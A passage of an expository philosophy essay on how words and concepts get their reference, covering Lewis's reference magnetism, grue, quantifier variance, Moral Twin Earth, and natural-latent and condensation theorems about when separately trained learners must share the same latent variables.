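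Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests a simple way of making this precise, which is to count the logical connectives in each definition and add up the totals for all the words. We can then write the theory as a rule:

score = fit with use − *k* × (total length of the definitions)

The correct interpretation is the one with the highest score. The number *k* determines how much a gain in naturalness can make up for a loss of fit. Lewis leaves this trade-off vague and accepts that this makes reference somewhat indeterminate.

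Suppose that, in the language of physics, the definitions of green and blue each take 20 connectives and the definition of "examined before *t*" takes 10. (These numbers are invented.) The definition of grue needs all of these, with "examined before *t*" appearing twice, and four more connectives to join them. Its length is therefore 20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 4 = 64, and the same goes for bleen. Now compare two interpretations of our words "green" and "blue", with *k* set to 1 and fit measured by 1,000 verdicts that people have given about things they have examined:

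| Interpretation | Fit | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" means green and "blue" means blue | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| "Green" means grue and "blue" means bleen | 1,000 | 128 | 872 |

Both interpretations fit the verdicts perfectly, but the first is better because it is shorter. People also believe that all emeralds are green, including those nobody will ever dig up, and this belief is false if "green" means grue. Reinterpreting "emerald" to cover undiscovered sapphires instead of undiscovered emeralds would make the belief true again, but it would also make the second interpretation even longer.

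Use can still outweigh naturalness. Lewis points out that "grue" is a word of our language and means grue. If we interpreted it as green, its length would fall by 44, but many of philosophers' statements about it would be false. If there are 100 such statements, the loss in truth outweighs the gain in naturalness.

The rule gives this result only because the definitions have to start from physics. If they started from grue and bleen, the definitions of green and blue would be longer. So Lewis needs the world itself to make some properties more natural than others. Putnam called this idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physics claims to discover which properties are special in this way, so anyone who takes physics at face value should accept the idea.

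Naturalness helps much less with Quine's rabbits because, as Lewis acknowledges in a note, rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts seem almost as natural as rabbits.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam had an answer ready for proposals of this kind. He held that any constraint we propose on reference is "just more theory", which can itself be reinterpreted. Suppose we add the sentence "Words refer to natural things" to our theory. A shuffled interpretation can also change the reference of "refer" and "natural", and so make the whole enlarged theory true while "cat" refers to cats\*. Putnam says the same about causal theories, because "cause" can be reinterpreted too.

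Lewis answers that this misunderstands what a constraint is. He proposes that the correct interpretation must assign natural referents, not make a certain sentence about naturalness true. A shuffled interpretation may make the sentence true, but its referents are still unnatural. Michael Devitt had argued earlier that a causal theorist can reply similarly, by saying that the interpretation must respect actual causal connections.

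A critic may then ask what fixes the reference of "natural" in Lewis's answer. If he appeals to naturalness again, he seems to beg the question, and if he appeals to something else, the critic can repeat the challenge. Lewis thinks this shows only that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. A description of how reference works can be true, and can have a definite meaning because reference does work that way, even if it cannot convince a determined opponent.

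Lewis also thinks Putnam's charge rests on the tempting assumption that reference works as it does because we decided it should. Such a decision would itself be something we say or think, so it would need interpreting along with everything else. Lewis concludes that thinkers don't determine what they refer to, or even how it is determined. This takes Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head further than the Twin Earth argument did.

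### "Something" and "everything"

The shuffled interpretations keep the ordinary meanings of logical words. Ted Sider argues that the world must help fix these meanings too. People have used "everything" in a limited number of sentences, and another meaning might agree with the ordinary one in all of those sentences but differ from it in others. Sider proposes that the ordinary meaning is more natural than the alternatives because reality has a logical structure as well as natural properties.

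Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* argues that this holds even if we appeal to how we would use the word if we were perfectly rational and could form sentences of any length. Sud assumes that the truth conditions of every sentence are already settled, and asks whether natural properties then fix what the individual words mean. Given a modest assumption about the limits of what our language can express, he proves that they still leave the meaning of "something" radically indeterminate. Given a slightly stronger assumption, they also fail to fix the meanings of ordinary predicates, which is what Lewis introduced them to do. Sud concludes that anyone persuaded by Lewis's reply to Putnam should also accept Sider's extension, though one could instead take the result as a reason to doubt Lewis's reply.

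### Where the score gives no answer or a wrong one

Sometimes a strange interpretation is as natural as the ordinary one. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* gives the example of a tiny language with two names and one relation. On one interpretation, "a" means Janet, "b" means John and "R" means "is below". On the other, "a" means John, "b" means Janet and "R" means "is above". On either interpretation, "aRb" is true exactly when Janet is below John. Since "above" is no less natural than "below", the rule of preferring the more natural interpretation gives no reason to pick one over the other.

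The sprinter example raises a worse problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement also interprets the three names as the numbers 3, 4 and 5, and "is Jamaican" as "is odd", which makes the same simple sentences true. Defining "Jamaican" in terms of mass and charge would take an enormous number of steps, whereas defining "odd" in arithmetic would take very few. If basic mathematical notions don't count against an interpretation, the rule may favour the arithmetical one. For this reason, Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that naturalness can exclude arithmetical interpretations. Williams (2007) develops the related objection that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, Lewis's rule can make our words refer determinately to the wrong things.

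A defender of naturalness can add other constraints, such as causal contact with the thing referred to, which rules out numbers. Naturalness would then have to decide only between the remaining candidates. In a case Williams (2011) describes, physicists' use of "mass" before the twentieth century fitted two quantities equally well, a body's rest mass and a quantity that also includes its energy of motion. Hartry Field concluded that Newton's word referred indeterminately to both, and Lewis used the case as an example of harmless indeterminacy. Williams notes that physicists now tend to use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting, and that we naturally take Newton to have meant rest mass too. This interpretation makes sense if a word refers to the more natural quantity when use doesn't decide between them. But it might also reflect our habit of reading our own use of the word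 into his books.

### Why naturalness should matter

Even if the rule gave the right answers, we would want to know why a property's naturalness should affect what people mean. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Lewis believed the simple rule. In *Against magnetism* and a later blog post, *Lewis on magnetism*, he argues that Lewis was answering Putnam on Putnam's own terms. Elsewhere Lewis held that a community's conventions fix the truth conditions of its sentences, and that these conventions depend on what its members believe and intend. On this view, naturalness affects meaning because it helps fix the content of people's beliefs and desires.

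Schwarz illustrates this with a woman, Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour and everything she has seen would also fit a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would exclude this content partly because it is less natural. Schwarz thinks we can do without naturalness even here, because our ordinary understanding of people already rules out such desires. He admits that one of Lewis's footnotes is evidence against his reading of Lewis. In it, Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible to be referred to, and that we refer to them by default when we do nothing to favour their rivals.

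Williams (2011) gives naturalness a less mysterious role. He treats the correct assignment of meanings as the one in the best theory of a community's language, and simplicity is part of what makes a theory good. But we can make any theory look simple by inventing the right words. Someone could define *F* as "is such that the whole of physics is true" and then state all of physics as "something is *F*". Lewis met this problem in his account of laws of nature, and answered that we should compare theories only after writing them in terms of natural properties. If we treat theories of meaning the same way, an interpretation with unnatural referents is a more complicated theory, so the preference for natural referents needs no separate justification.

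In later work, including *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams relies on rationality instead. The correct interpretation of a person is roughly the one that makes her beliefs and actions most reasonable, given her evidence. Suppose she has examined many emeralds and expects the next one to look the same. She is generalising sensibly if her concept is GREEN, but in a way we would criticise in anyone if it is GRUE. So we should interpret her as thinking about green. As Sud notes, Williams does not accept Lewis's rule, although his own theory gives similar results.

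This explains why content should favour green, but it relies on the claim that it is more reasonable to generalise about green things than about grue ones. If that is because green is a more natural property, the world's own categories still help fix content. If it is because of entrenchment, as Goodman thought, then a community's past practice helps fix content instead, and a community with a different past could reasonably have different concepts.

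### Many good ways to classify

Lewis's theory needs some properties to be more natural than others, but this does not mean that only one classification is correct. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends promiscuous realism, the view that there are many real groupings, which overlap and cut across one another. Which grouping matters depends on what people are trying to do. In one of his examples, botanists traditionally placed onions and garlic in the lily family, though nobody calls them lilies. A gardener's or a cook's grouping is just as real, since its plants resemble one another in the ways that matter to gardeners or cooks. Biologists, too, may need to group organisms by descent for one purpose and by whether they can interbreed for another.

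On this view, the whaleman and the anatomist could both have been right in *Maurice v. Judd*. Whales really do share a streamlined body and a life in the sea with salmon, and ancestors and anatomy with cows. The view still rules out some classifications, such as one that groups whales with teaspoons and Tuesdays, because it reflects no similarity that anyone could use.

Richard Boyd set a stricter test for being a kind. He thought many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causes. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways under similar pressures. No single property in the cluster is necessary, so a white tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. There may be borderline cases, because the causes don't hold the cluster together perfectly. We can learn about such a kind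 from a sample because the causes that produced the features we have seen are likely to produce them in the next case.

Measuring naturalness by the length of a definition works badly for Boyd's clusters. A definition of tigers in terms of physics would be extremely long, and an exact one may not exist, but the kind is still useful for prediction. Boyd's test doesn't group cows on dark nights with horses, because nothing holds them together. But the test may not yield a single set of categories, since the same animal belongs to many clusters, and Boyd thought that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on what scientists in a given field are trying to explain.

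If Dupré or Boyd is right, nature supplies standards that a thinker can fail to meet, but something else has to determine which one applies to her. The child on the ferry has met animals that share a shape, a habitat and, more loosely, ancestors. Her own interests, or those of the people she defers to, would have to determine which of these similarities counts. Agreement among classifiers would not settle whether there is one correct scheme. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) likewise argue that a structure shared by separately trained AI models need not be the fundamental structure of reality.

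### How many things there are

Dupré and Boyd disagree about how to group things, but one might also doubt that there is a single correct answer to what things exist. If we count only individuals, the three sprinters are three things. If any things together make up a further thing, there are seven: the three men, the three pairs and the trio. Putnam used an example like this to argue that the number of objects depends on the language we choose.

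Eli Hirsch defends a careful version of this idea, called quantifier variance. Quantifiers are words such as "something" and "everything", and Hirsch thinks they could have had any of several meanings, none of which describes the world better than the rest. Someone who says "there are three things" and someone who says "there are seven" can both speak truly, because they mean different things by "there are". The first speaker can translate the second, whose sentence "there is something made up of Bolt and Powell" is true in his language whenever Bolt and Powell both exist. Neither language creates any objects, and neither speaker is missing any fact about the sprinters.

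Hirsch also describes a community that speaks of "incars". An incar is a car, or the part of a car, that is inside a garage. When a car drives out of a garage, we say that one object moves and stays the same size. This community says that an incar shrinks at the doorway until it no longer exists. They can predict everything we can. Their way of speaking seems perverse, but it is hard to find a fact they have got wrong.

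Hirsch relies on charity, the principle that we should interpret people so that most of what they say is true. Sider holds that one meaning of "there is" matches the structure of reality better than the others, so a community could describe the world badly even if everything it said was true in its own language. He adds that philosophers could agree to use "there is" with this best meaning, whatever ordinary speakers mean by it. The philosophers' dispute about the sprinters would then have a correct answer. Hirsch and Sider disagree about whether such a meaning exists, and neither the sprinters' behaviour nor the speakers' can settle it.

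### Languages built unlike ours

Languages in which we would count three sprinters or seven, and even the language with a word for incars, all have names for objects and predicates that are true of those objects. In *Alien Structure*, Matti Eklund asks whether languages could differ from ours much more deeply, and whether one of them might represent reality better than any language we know.

We can start to describe such a language with the sentence "It is raining", in which "it" does not refer to anything. We can imagine speakers who report everything this way, saying "It is rabbiting in the field" instead of "There is a rabbit in the field". Quine suspected that the language in his example might achieve what ours does with structures so different that it would make little sense to ask what its terms refer to. Logicians have gone further and shown how to do without the variables we use to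 talk about objects. Instead of saying that some object is a fish and is grey, a speaker can combine the predicates "fish" and "grey" into one and add a sign that turns the result into a complete sentence.

Such languages create a problem for the idea of one correct set of categories. Lewis's rule compares interpretations that all assign objects to names and properties to predicates. If reality is not made up of objects that have properties, even the best of these interpretations would match it poorly. But a sceptic can ask whether the new languages differ from ours or merely state the same facts in another notation. If we can translate every sentence of the rabbiting language into English, it is hard to see what makes either language closer to reality than the other, and if we cannot, it is hard to say what its speakers mean.

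### Moral Twin Earth

So far the candidates for reference have mostly been physical things and their groupings. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested theories of reference on moral words in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). Their target was the view, which Boyd defended, that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it, much as contact with H2O regulates our use of "water". ("Natural" here means only that the property is of a kind that science can study.)

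Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "right" ultimately depends on how much an action benefits everyone. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to guide their choices and to praise and blame. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and their use of the word depends on whether an action fulfills certain duties. Saving several people from harm by breaking a promise may be "right" on Earth but not on Moral Twin Earth.

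If causal regulation fixes reference, the two words refer to different properties, so the two communities don't contradict each other. That result is plausible for "water" on the original Twin Earth, but Horgan and Timmons think we would not accept it in the moral case. If the two communities met, they would argue about what is right and believe they were disagreeing. So the view implies that the two words differ in meaning, when they seem to mean the same thing.

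In *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016), Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson reply on behalf of moral realists. Suppose there is a moral property that is much more natural than its rivals. It may fit each community's use a little less well than the property that regulates that use, and still have the best overall score for both:

| Candidate for "right" | Fit on Earth | Fit on Moral Twin Earth | Length | Score on Earth | Score on Moral Twin Earth |
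|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What regulates use on Earth | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| What regulates use on Moral Twin Earth | 60 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The more natural moral property | 90 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

With these invented numbers, both words refer to the third property. So when the two communities give opposite verdicts on the same action, they really disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken.

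The solution works only if such a property exists. If a property is natural to the extent that it has a short definition in terms of physics, it is doubtful that any moral property qualifies. A realist needs another measure, such as how much a property explains, and a reason to think that a moral property does well on it. The solution also seems to allow for disagreement in fewer cases than our judgments do. If the fit of the third property fell to 75 on each planet, its score would be 65, and each word would refer to the property that regulates its use. Yet people who used "right" to guide their choices would probably still seem to disagree with us, even if their verdicts were very different from ours.

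If "right" refers to an unusually natural property, then a moral theory's simplicity is some evidence that it is true, as simplicity often is in physics. Some philosophers would welcome this, but others think morality is complicated and that a theory with one neat principle is more likely to have left something out.

Williams's appeal to rationality leads to a different explanation, which he gives in *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018). His example is the concept of moral wrongness. People who judge an act wrong go on to blame whoever did it. If the correct interpretation makes people as reasonable as possible, their concept should refer to the acts for which blame is in fact appropriate. Two communities that use a word this way use it to refer to the same property, no matter how much their verdicts differ, and the property does not need a short definition in physics. But this works only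 if there is a fact about when blame is appropriate that holds for both communities, which is much of what a sceptic about moral realism denies.

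## When two learned models must contain the same variables

Two learners might end up with the same concepts because they are modelling the same data, whether or not the world has one correct set of categories. A learner's internal model usually contains latent variables, which are quantities used to explain observations but not directly observed, such as a coin's bias or the temperature of a gas. If every good model of the same observations had to contain the same latent variables, learners could share some of their concepts without communicating.

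Two learned models can make equally good predictions and still contain different variables. Suppose Ann and Ben watch a machine print a long series of heads and tails. Ann thinks it is flipping a coin with a fixed bias, and at the start she considers every bias equally likely. Ben thinks it is drawing balls from an urn. The urn begins with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and after each draw the machine puts the ball back along with a new one of the same kind. After *n* results that include *k* heads, both of them think the probability that the next result is heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). They therefore agree about the probability of every possible series, so no result could favour one model over the other. Yet Ann's model contains a bias that stays the same, while Ben's contains an urn whose contents change with every draw.

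### Agreement in prediction

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with very different starting opinions will, under certain conditions, come to make the same predictions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem using two observers of one endless stream of data. The distance between them at any point is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If the observers agree at the start about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that this distance will shrink towards zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the result for people choosing among the same hypotheses, where the requirement is that neither person rules out hypotheses that the other takes seriously.

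In QuantEcon's example, one observer expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and the other expects about 89%, but neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1. After 500 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the results were. Their forecasts of all future flips merge more slowly, because small differences about each flip add up. In a simulation of 80 coins, with biases drawn from the first observer's prior, the average distance between these forecasts fell from 0.99 to 0.49 after 500 flips and to 0.30 after 2,000.

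Two observers who are certain of different biases for the same coin never merge. If one is sure that the chance of heads is 30% and the other is sure that it is 75%, they will disagree by 45 percentage points about every flip. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart use a condition somewhat weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's. From it, it follows only that each person is certain the two of them will either reach consensus or polarize.

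They also show that a single piece of shared evidence can make people's beliefs diverge. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and another thinks it is 90% likely. A fair coin "matches" the claim if it lands heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false. Before the toss, both people think a match is 50% likely. When they see the coin land heads, the first person's probability for a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%, although neither has reasoned badly.

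Even where the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, it concerns only predictions about the data. Ann and Ben satisfy its condition, since their predictions are identical from the first flip, but their latent variables still differ. Machine learning researchers use the term identifiability for the question of when observations determine a model's latent structure. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), most existing identifiability guarantees cover one type of model at a time, so they help only if we already know what type of model each learner has.

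### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for a guarantee that covers a much wider range of models. They ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of whatever latent variable another learner, Bob, may be using. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's. They trace the difficulty to Quine's point that models with the same predictions can differ completely inside. Alice and Bob have to meet two conditions:

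- **Agreement on observables.** They give the same probability to every combination of values of two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation.** In each model, the latent variable Λ explains the whole connection between the two observables. Once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ gives us no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Suppose a machine prints two words a day. Each morning it flips a fair coin to choose a topic, fish or trees. If the topic is fish, each word is "cod" or "eel", chosen with equal probability and independently of the other word. If the topic is trees, each word is "oak" or "elm", chosen in the same way. Alice's latent variable is the topic. It mediates between the words, because once we know the topic is fish, seeing "cod" first doesn't help us predict whether the second word will be "cod" or "eel".

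We can also work out the topic from either word alone, since "cod" and "eel" each show that it is fish. Wentworth and Lorell call this property redundancy. A latent variable is redundant if it is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. It is a natural latent if it both mediates and is redundant.

Their main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. The proof is short for two observables and no approximation. Let *R* be the redundant variable, and fix any value of the mediator. Given that value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so anything we calculate from *X*₁ is independent of anything we calculate from *X*₂. We can calculate *R* from either one, so *R* is independent of itself given that value. This is possible only if *R* can't vary while the mediator is fixed, which means the mediator determines *R*.

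Now suppose Bob has never thought about topics. He believes the machine picks the first word at random from the four and then picks a second word that goes with it. His latent variable is the first word. This variable mediates, so by the theorem it must determine Alice's topic. It does, because "cod" or "eel" shows that the topic is fish, and "oak" or "elm" shows that it is trees. The same would hold for any other latent variable Bob used, provided that it mediates and his predictions agree with Alice's.

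So if Alice's latent is natural, she has her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that she has it only if her latent is natural:

1. *X*₁ trivially mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so Bob might use *X*₁ as his latent variable. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁.
2. Bob might equally use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ as well. It is therefore redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

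The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's first word determines Alice's topic, but her topic doesn't determine his first word, so he may draw many distinctions that she doesn't. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the learners have the same variable under different labels.

A natural latent is also the smallest variable that mediates, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that this is why many different minds might converge on natural latents in practice. A system with limited memory that has to predict one part of its surroundings from another would tend to keep only the information it needs.

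### Nearly redundant variables

Hardly anything in ordinary life is exactly redundant, so the results need to hold when redundancy is only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value we know has an entropy of 0. One variable approximately determines another if knowing the first leaves little entropy in the second.

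In the paper's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

How much uncertainty about the first batch's median remains after seeing the second batch depends on the coins whose bias is close to one half. Carol can estimate a coin's bias to within roughly 0.03 from 1,000 flips, so the second batch leaves substantial doubt about the first median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. She thinks the chance of this is about 6%, and in those cases her uncertainty is up to 1 bit. This suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058.

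In the approximate theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So if we know the coin's bias, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about the median of the first batch, compared with a full bit before we knew anything. (A more careful proof for this case reduces the bound to 0.058.)

The theorem also covers Ben's urn. Its contents after the first 1,000 draws mediate between the first batch and the second. They also determine the first median, because if most of the balls are marked "heads", most of the draws were heads too. Ann and Ben disagree about what is inside the machine, but the value of either one's latent variable is enough to tell, almost always correctly, which side came up more often.

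The median is redundant but does not mediate, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time usually produce the same median. The exact bias mediates but is not redundant, since no batch of flips reveals all its decimal places. A rounded value of the bias comes closer to being a natural latent. Coarser rounding makes either batch more likely to reveal the value, but the value then explains less of what the two batches have in common.

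Temperature is a better example, because even a small volume of gas contains an enormous number of molecules. In a sealed container of gas that has settled down, measuring either of two chunks some distance apart gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of both, so temperature is nearly redundant. Temperature also nearly mediates, because collisions quickly scramble the details of how individual molecules move. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the molecules in the other. If Wentworth and Lorell are right about this case, a physicist whose model explained why distant parts of the gas are alike would have some variable from which we could calculate temperature, even if the physicist had never heard of it.

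### Filing information by what it concerns

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables. Many concepts concern only some of the observables, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is meant to handle such concepts too. Its basic unit is a piece of information paired with the set of observables it concerns.

Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better. Suppose that answers about fluid mechanics and about population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own chapter on the equations, a clerk helping a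 visitor who asks about both subjects has to carry the same material twice. Putting the equations in a third notebook tagged for both subjects avoids this duplication.

Suppose the word machine now prints three words a day, all on the same topic. The topic takes 1 bit to record, and so does the choice between the topic's two words, so each word by itself contains 2 bits. The three words together contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice. Compare three filing systems:

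- The first stores each complete word in its own file.
- The second has a topic file tagged for all three words, and a file for each word that records only the choice.
- The third tags the topic file for only the second and third words. The first word's file must then contain the complete word, because a clerk who is asked about that word will not fetch the topic.

The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch for different queries:

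| | First word | Second and third words | First and second words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Least possible** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Complete words only** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Topic filed under all three** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Topic filed under the second and third** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second system lets the clerk answer every query by reading as little as possible, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. The third contains the right concept but files it under the wrong observations, so the clerk reads the topic twice whenever someone asks about the first word together with another.

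A clerk who fetches a file always fetches every broader file too, meaning every file that has all of the first one's tags and more. Eisenstat's main score adjusts for this by counting only what each file adds to the broader ones. If Alice's file for the first word contains "cod" and Bob's contains only "the first of the topic's two words", their systems score the same, because both clerks will also have the topic file.

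This adjustment affects what two good filing systems have in common. We can work out Bob's entry from Alice's, but we also need the topic to work out hers from his. The agreement theorem therefore compares larger collections, each containing everything filed under a given set of observations or under any larger set that includes it. If two systems have perfect scores, their collections for the same set determine each other. In the example, every system with a perfect score must have a file for all three words that is equivalent to Alice's topic.

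The two theories are closely related. Given a natural latent, we can build a good filing system by filing the latent under all the observations and each observation under itself. The errors at most double. We can also start with a good filing system and gather every file that concerns more than one observation. Together these files mediate between the observations, and we can recover them from the observations even if any one observation is missing. However, a natural latent must be recoverable from one observation alone, and these files might not be.

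The difference matters for data with several levels, such as a book on marine life with chapters on different animals. Suppose each page shows the subject of the book and of its own chapter. A single variable that explained all the similarities between pages would have to include every chapter's subject, but one page shows only its own chapter's. So there is no natural latent for the whole set of pages. Condensation can assign the book's subject to all the pages and each chapter's subject to the pages of that chapter.

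When scores are good but not perfect, some of the information in one model's variable may be spread over several neighbouring variables in the other. Proving that the variables match one to one takes further assumptions, such as that no two of them concern nearly the same observations. Suppose two people summarise a long random walk by recording its position at different moments. Their records won't match one to one, although a few of one person's records may nearly determine each of the other's. It is unclear how far results of this kind extend, and most of the examples that satisfy the stronger assumptions are artificial and involve dice. Researchers have also computed the score for features taken from small language models, but they did not test whether two sets of features with good scores agree, which is what the theorem is about.

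### What the learners must already share

Both theories start by assuming some agreement, and the more they assume, the less they explain about shared concepts. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, compares this starting point to the readings of scientific instruments. If two learners recognise the same few variables, the theorems can show that they also share variables that are more abstract.

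Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the learners assign the same probabilities to those readings. This assumption excludes Goodman's puzzle without solving it. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue assigns different probabilities from ours, so the natural-latent theorem doesn't apply to her. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem may guarantee that she will eventually come to agree with us, provided she doesn't rule out green emeralds altogether, but the data give her no reason to change her mind until her predictions start to fail.

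The learners must also divide their observations in the same way, because different divisions can lead to different latent variables. Carol's 2,000 flips contain something close to a natural latent if she treats them as two batches, but not if she treats them as 2,000 separate observations, because one flip reveals very little about the bias. Demski describes a similar problem for a version of condensation that uses written messages instead of probabilities. Recording a single flip takes one symbol however biased the coin is, so a file about the bias saves no space unless we group the flips.

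In *Maurice v. Judd*, the two sides attended to different observations. Something like "built for life in the sea" explains why an animal's outward shape and habitat go together, and it groups whales with salmon. A different variable explains why an animal's bones and lungs go together, and it groups whales with cows. Each variable might come close to being natural for its own pair of observables, but neither determines the other, and the theorem doesn't require that either should. If Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on which features of animals to consider, a dispute like this one is largely settled before the theorem applies.

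Demski makes a related point about condensation, that dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on it. Eisenstat therefore calls the variables "given" rather than observed, and they may be concepts the learner already has. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what learners have in common without assuming a universally correct way to represent things. Demski notes that the mathematics still gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, up to relabelling. That set is correct relative to the given variables, so a learner who started with different ones could end up with a different set.

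The notebook story also assumes that visitors ask more than one question at a time, and it relies on a rule about fetching every tagged notebook. Demski thinks both are hard to defend except by pointing to the results they produce. If visitors asked only one question at a time, storing complete words would be at least as efficient as any other system, as the first column of the table shows, and there would be no reason to have a topic file. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, which presumably affects which concepts real thinkers use.

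### When no variable fits

Even learners who agree about all of this may have no natural latent to share. An exact one exists only if some fact can be recovered from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that fact. The heights of two sisters don't meet this condition. They are correlated, and facts about the parents and the household may explain why, but nobody could recover those facts from one sister's height. So the theorem implies that, for any explanation Alice gives, Bob could have a permitted model that doesn't determine it.

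The lack of a guarantee is not evidence that two people's concepts differ. The proof relies on a model in which Bob takes one of the observables as his latent variable, which here would mean explaining the resemblance between the sisters by the height of one of them. Few people would accept that explanation, and a learner who looked for common causes might well arrive at Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell claim that only natural latents carry a guarantee "absent further constraints", and real learners have further constraints, such as a preference for simple or causal explanations.

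Perfect condensation isn't always possible either, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a lamp that is on when the coins match and off when they don't. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third, so the three contain only 2 bits in total. If we store the state of each in its own file, answering a query about all three requires reading 3 bits. If we leave out the lamp's file and work out its state from the two coins, that query requires only 2 bits, but a query about the lamp alone also requires 2, when 1 would be enough if the lamp had its own file.

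The example is also symmetrical. One learner could take the two coins as basic and derive the lamp from them. Another could take the first coin and the lamp as basic and derive the second coin. Both would make the same predictions, and neither system is simpler, much as "green" and "grue" can each be defined from the other. The first system describes the causes correctly if the coins control the lamp, but we can't tell whether they do from a record of the three states alone.

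Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses this kind of relation to study shared concepts. Hu treats concepts as parts of a learner's experience, any of which can be recovered from the rest. The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data, so it applies to a single record of experience and doesn't need probabilities. Many divisions of experience pass the recovery test, so Hu ranks them by excess information, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of together. But a long record of the coins and the lamp can be split into the two coins, or into one coin and the lamp, with no excess either way, so this measure alone doesn't distinguish between them.

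Hu also suggests how people can come to share concepts while communicating so little. If I want to tell you that avocados are edible and you have never seen one, I can show you a few, and you will work out the rest of the category yourself. Hu calls these examples a seed, from which the listener reconstructs the concept using her own experience. The listener has to compute more when the speaker transmits less. It would take far more explanation to introduce "horse" to people who had never seen anything like a horse. The suggestion assumes that speaker and listener reconstruct concepts by the same procedure, which is a similarity between minds that one might have hoped to explain. Real learners could also only approximate such a procedure, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

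### Same variables, different reference

Two learners with the same latent variables may still have concepts about different things. In 1750, Oscar and his twin each have a model in which a latent variable, the kind of liquid in a lake, explains why a cupful from one end looks, tastes and boils like a cupful from the other. The two men give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, so their variables correspond perfectly. But if Putnam is right, Oscar's concept is true only of H2O and his twin's only of XYZ.

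The theorem applies to the twins even though their lakes are on different planets. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners are modelling the same environment, but their proofs use only the probabilities that the learners give to observations, and the twins share these. The theorem relates the twins' models to each other, whereas the twins differ in how each model is related to the liquid around it. Once chemists can tell H2O from XYZ, the theorem will no longer apply, because the two planets' observations will differ. But Putnam claimed that the words already differed in extension before anyone could tell the liquids apart.

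This gap can be easy to miss because "translation" has two senses. Wentworth and Lorell show that one learner's variables are translatable into another's in the sense that we can calculate the value of one variable from the value of the other. Dierig's argument about Twin Earth used a stricter sense, in which a correct translation never turns a true sentence into a false one. The twins' variables are translatable in the first sense, but their "water" sentences are not translatable in the second.

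Internalists might welcome this result because it partly answers critics of conceptual role semantics, who asked what could make two people's conceptual roles similar if their other concepts might differ too. When two learners agree about some observations, natural latents show how variables in their models can correspond even if the learners describe everything else differently. A two-factor theorist such as Block could use this to say what the internal factors of two people's concepts have in common, while holding that the environment determines the external factor.

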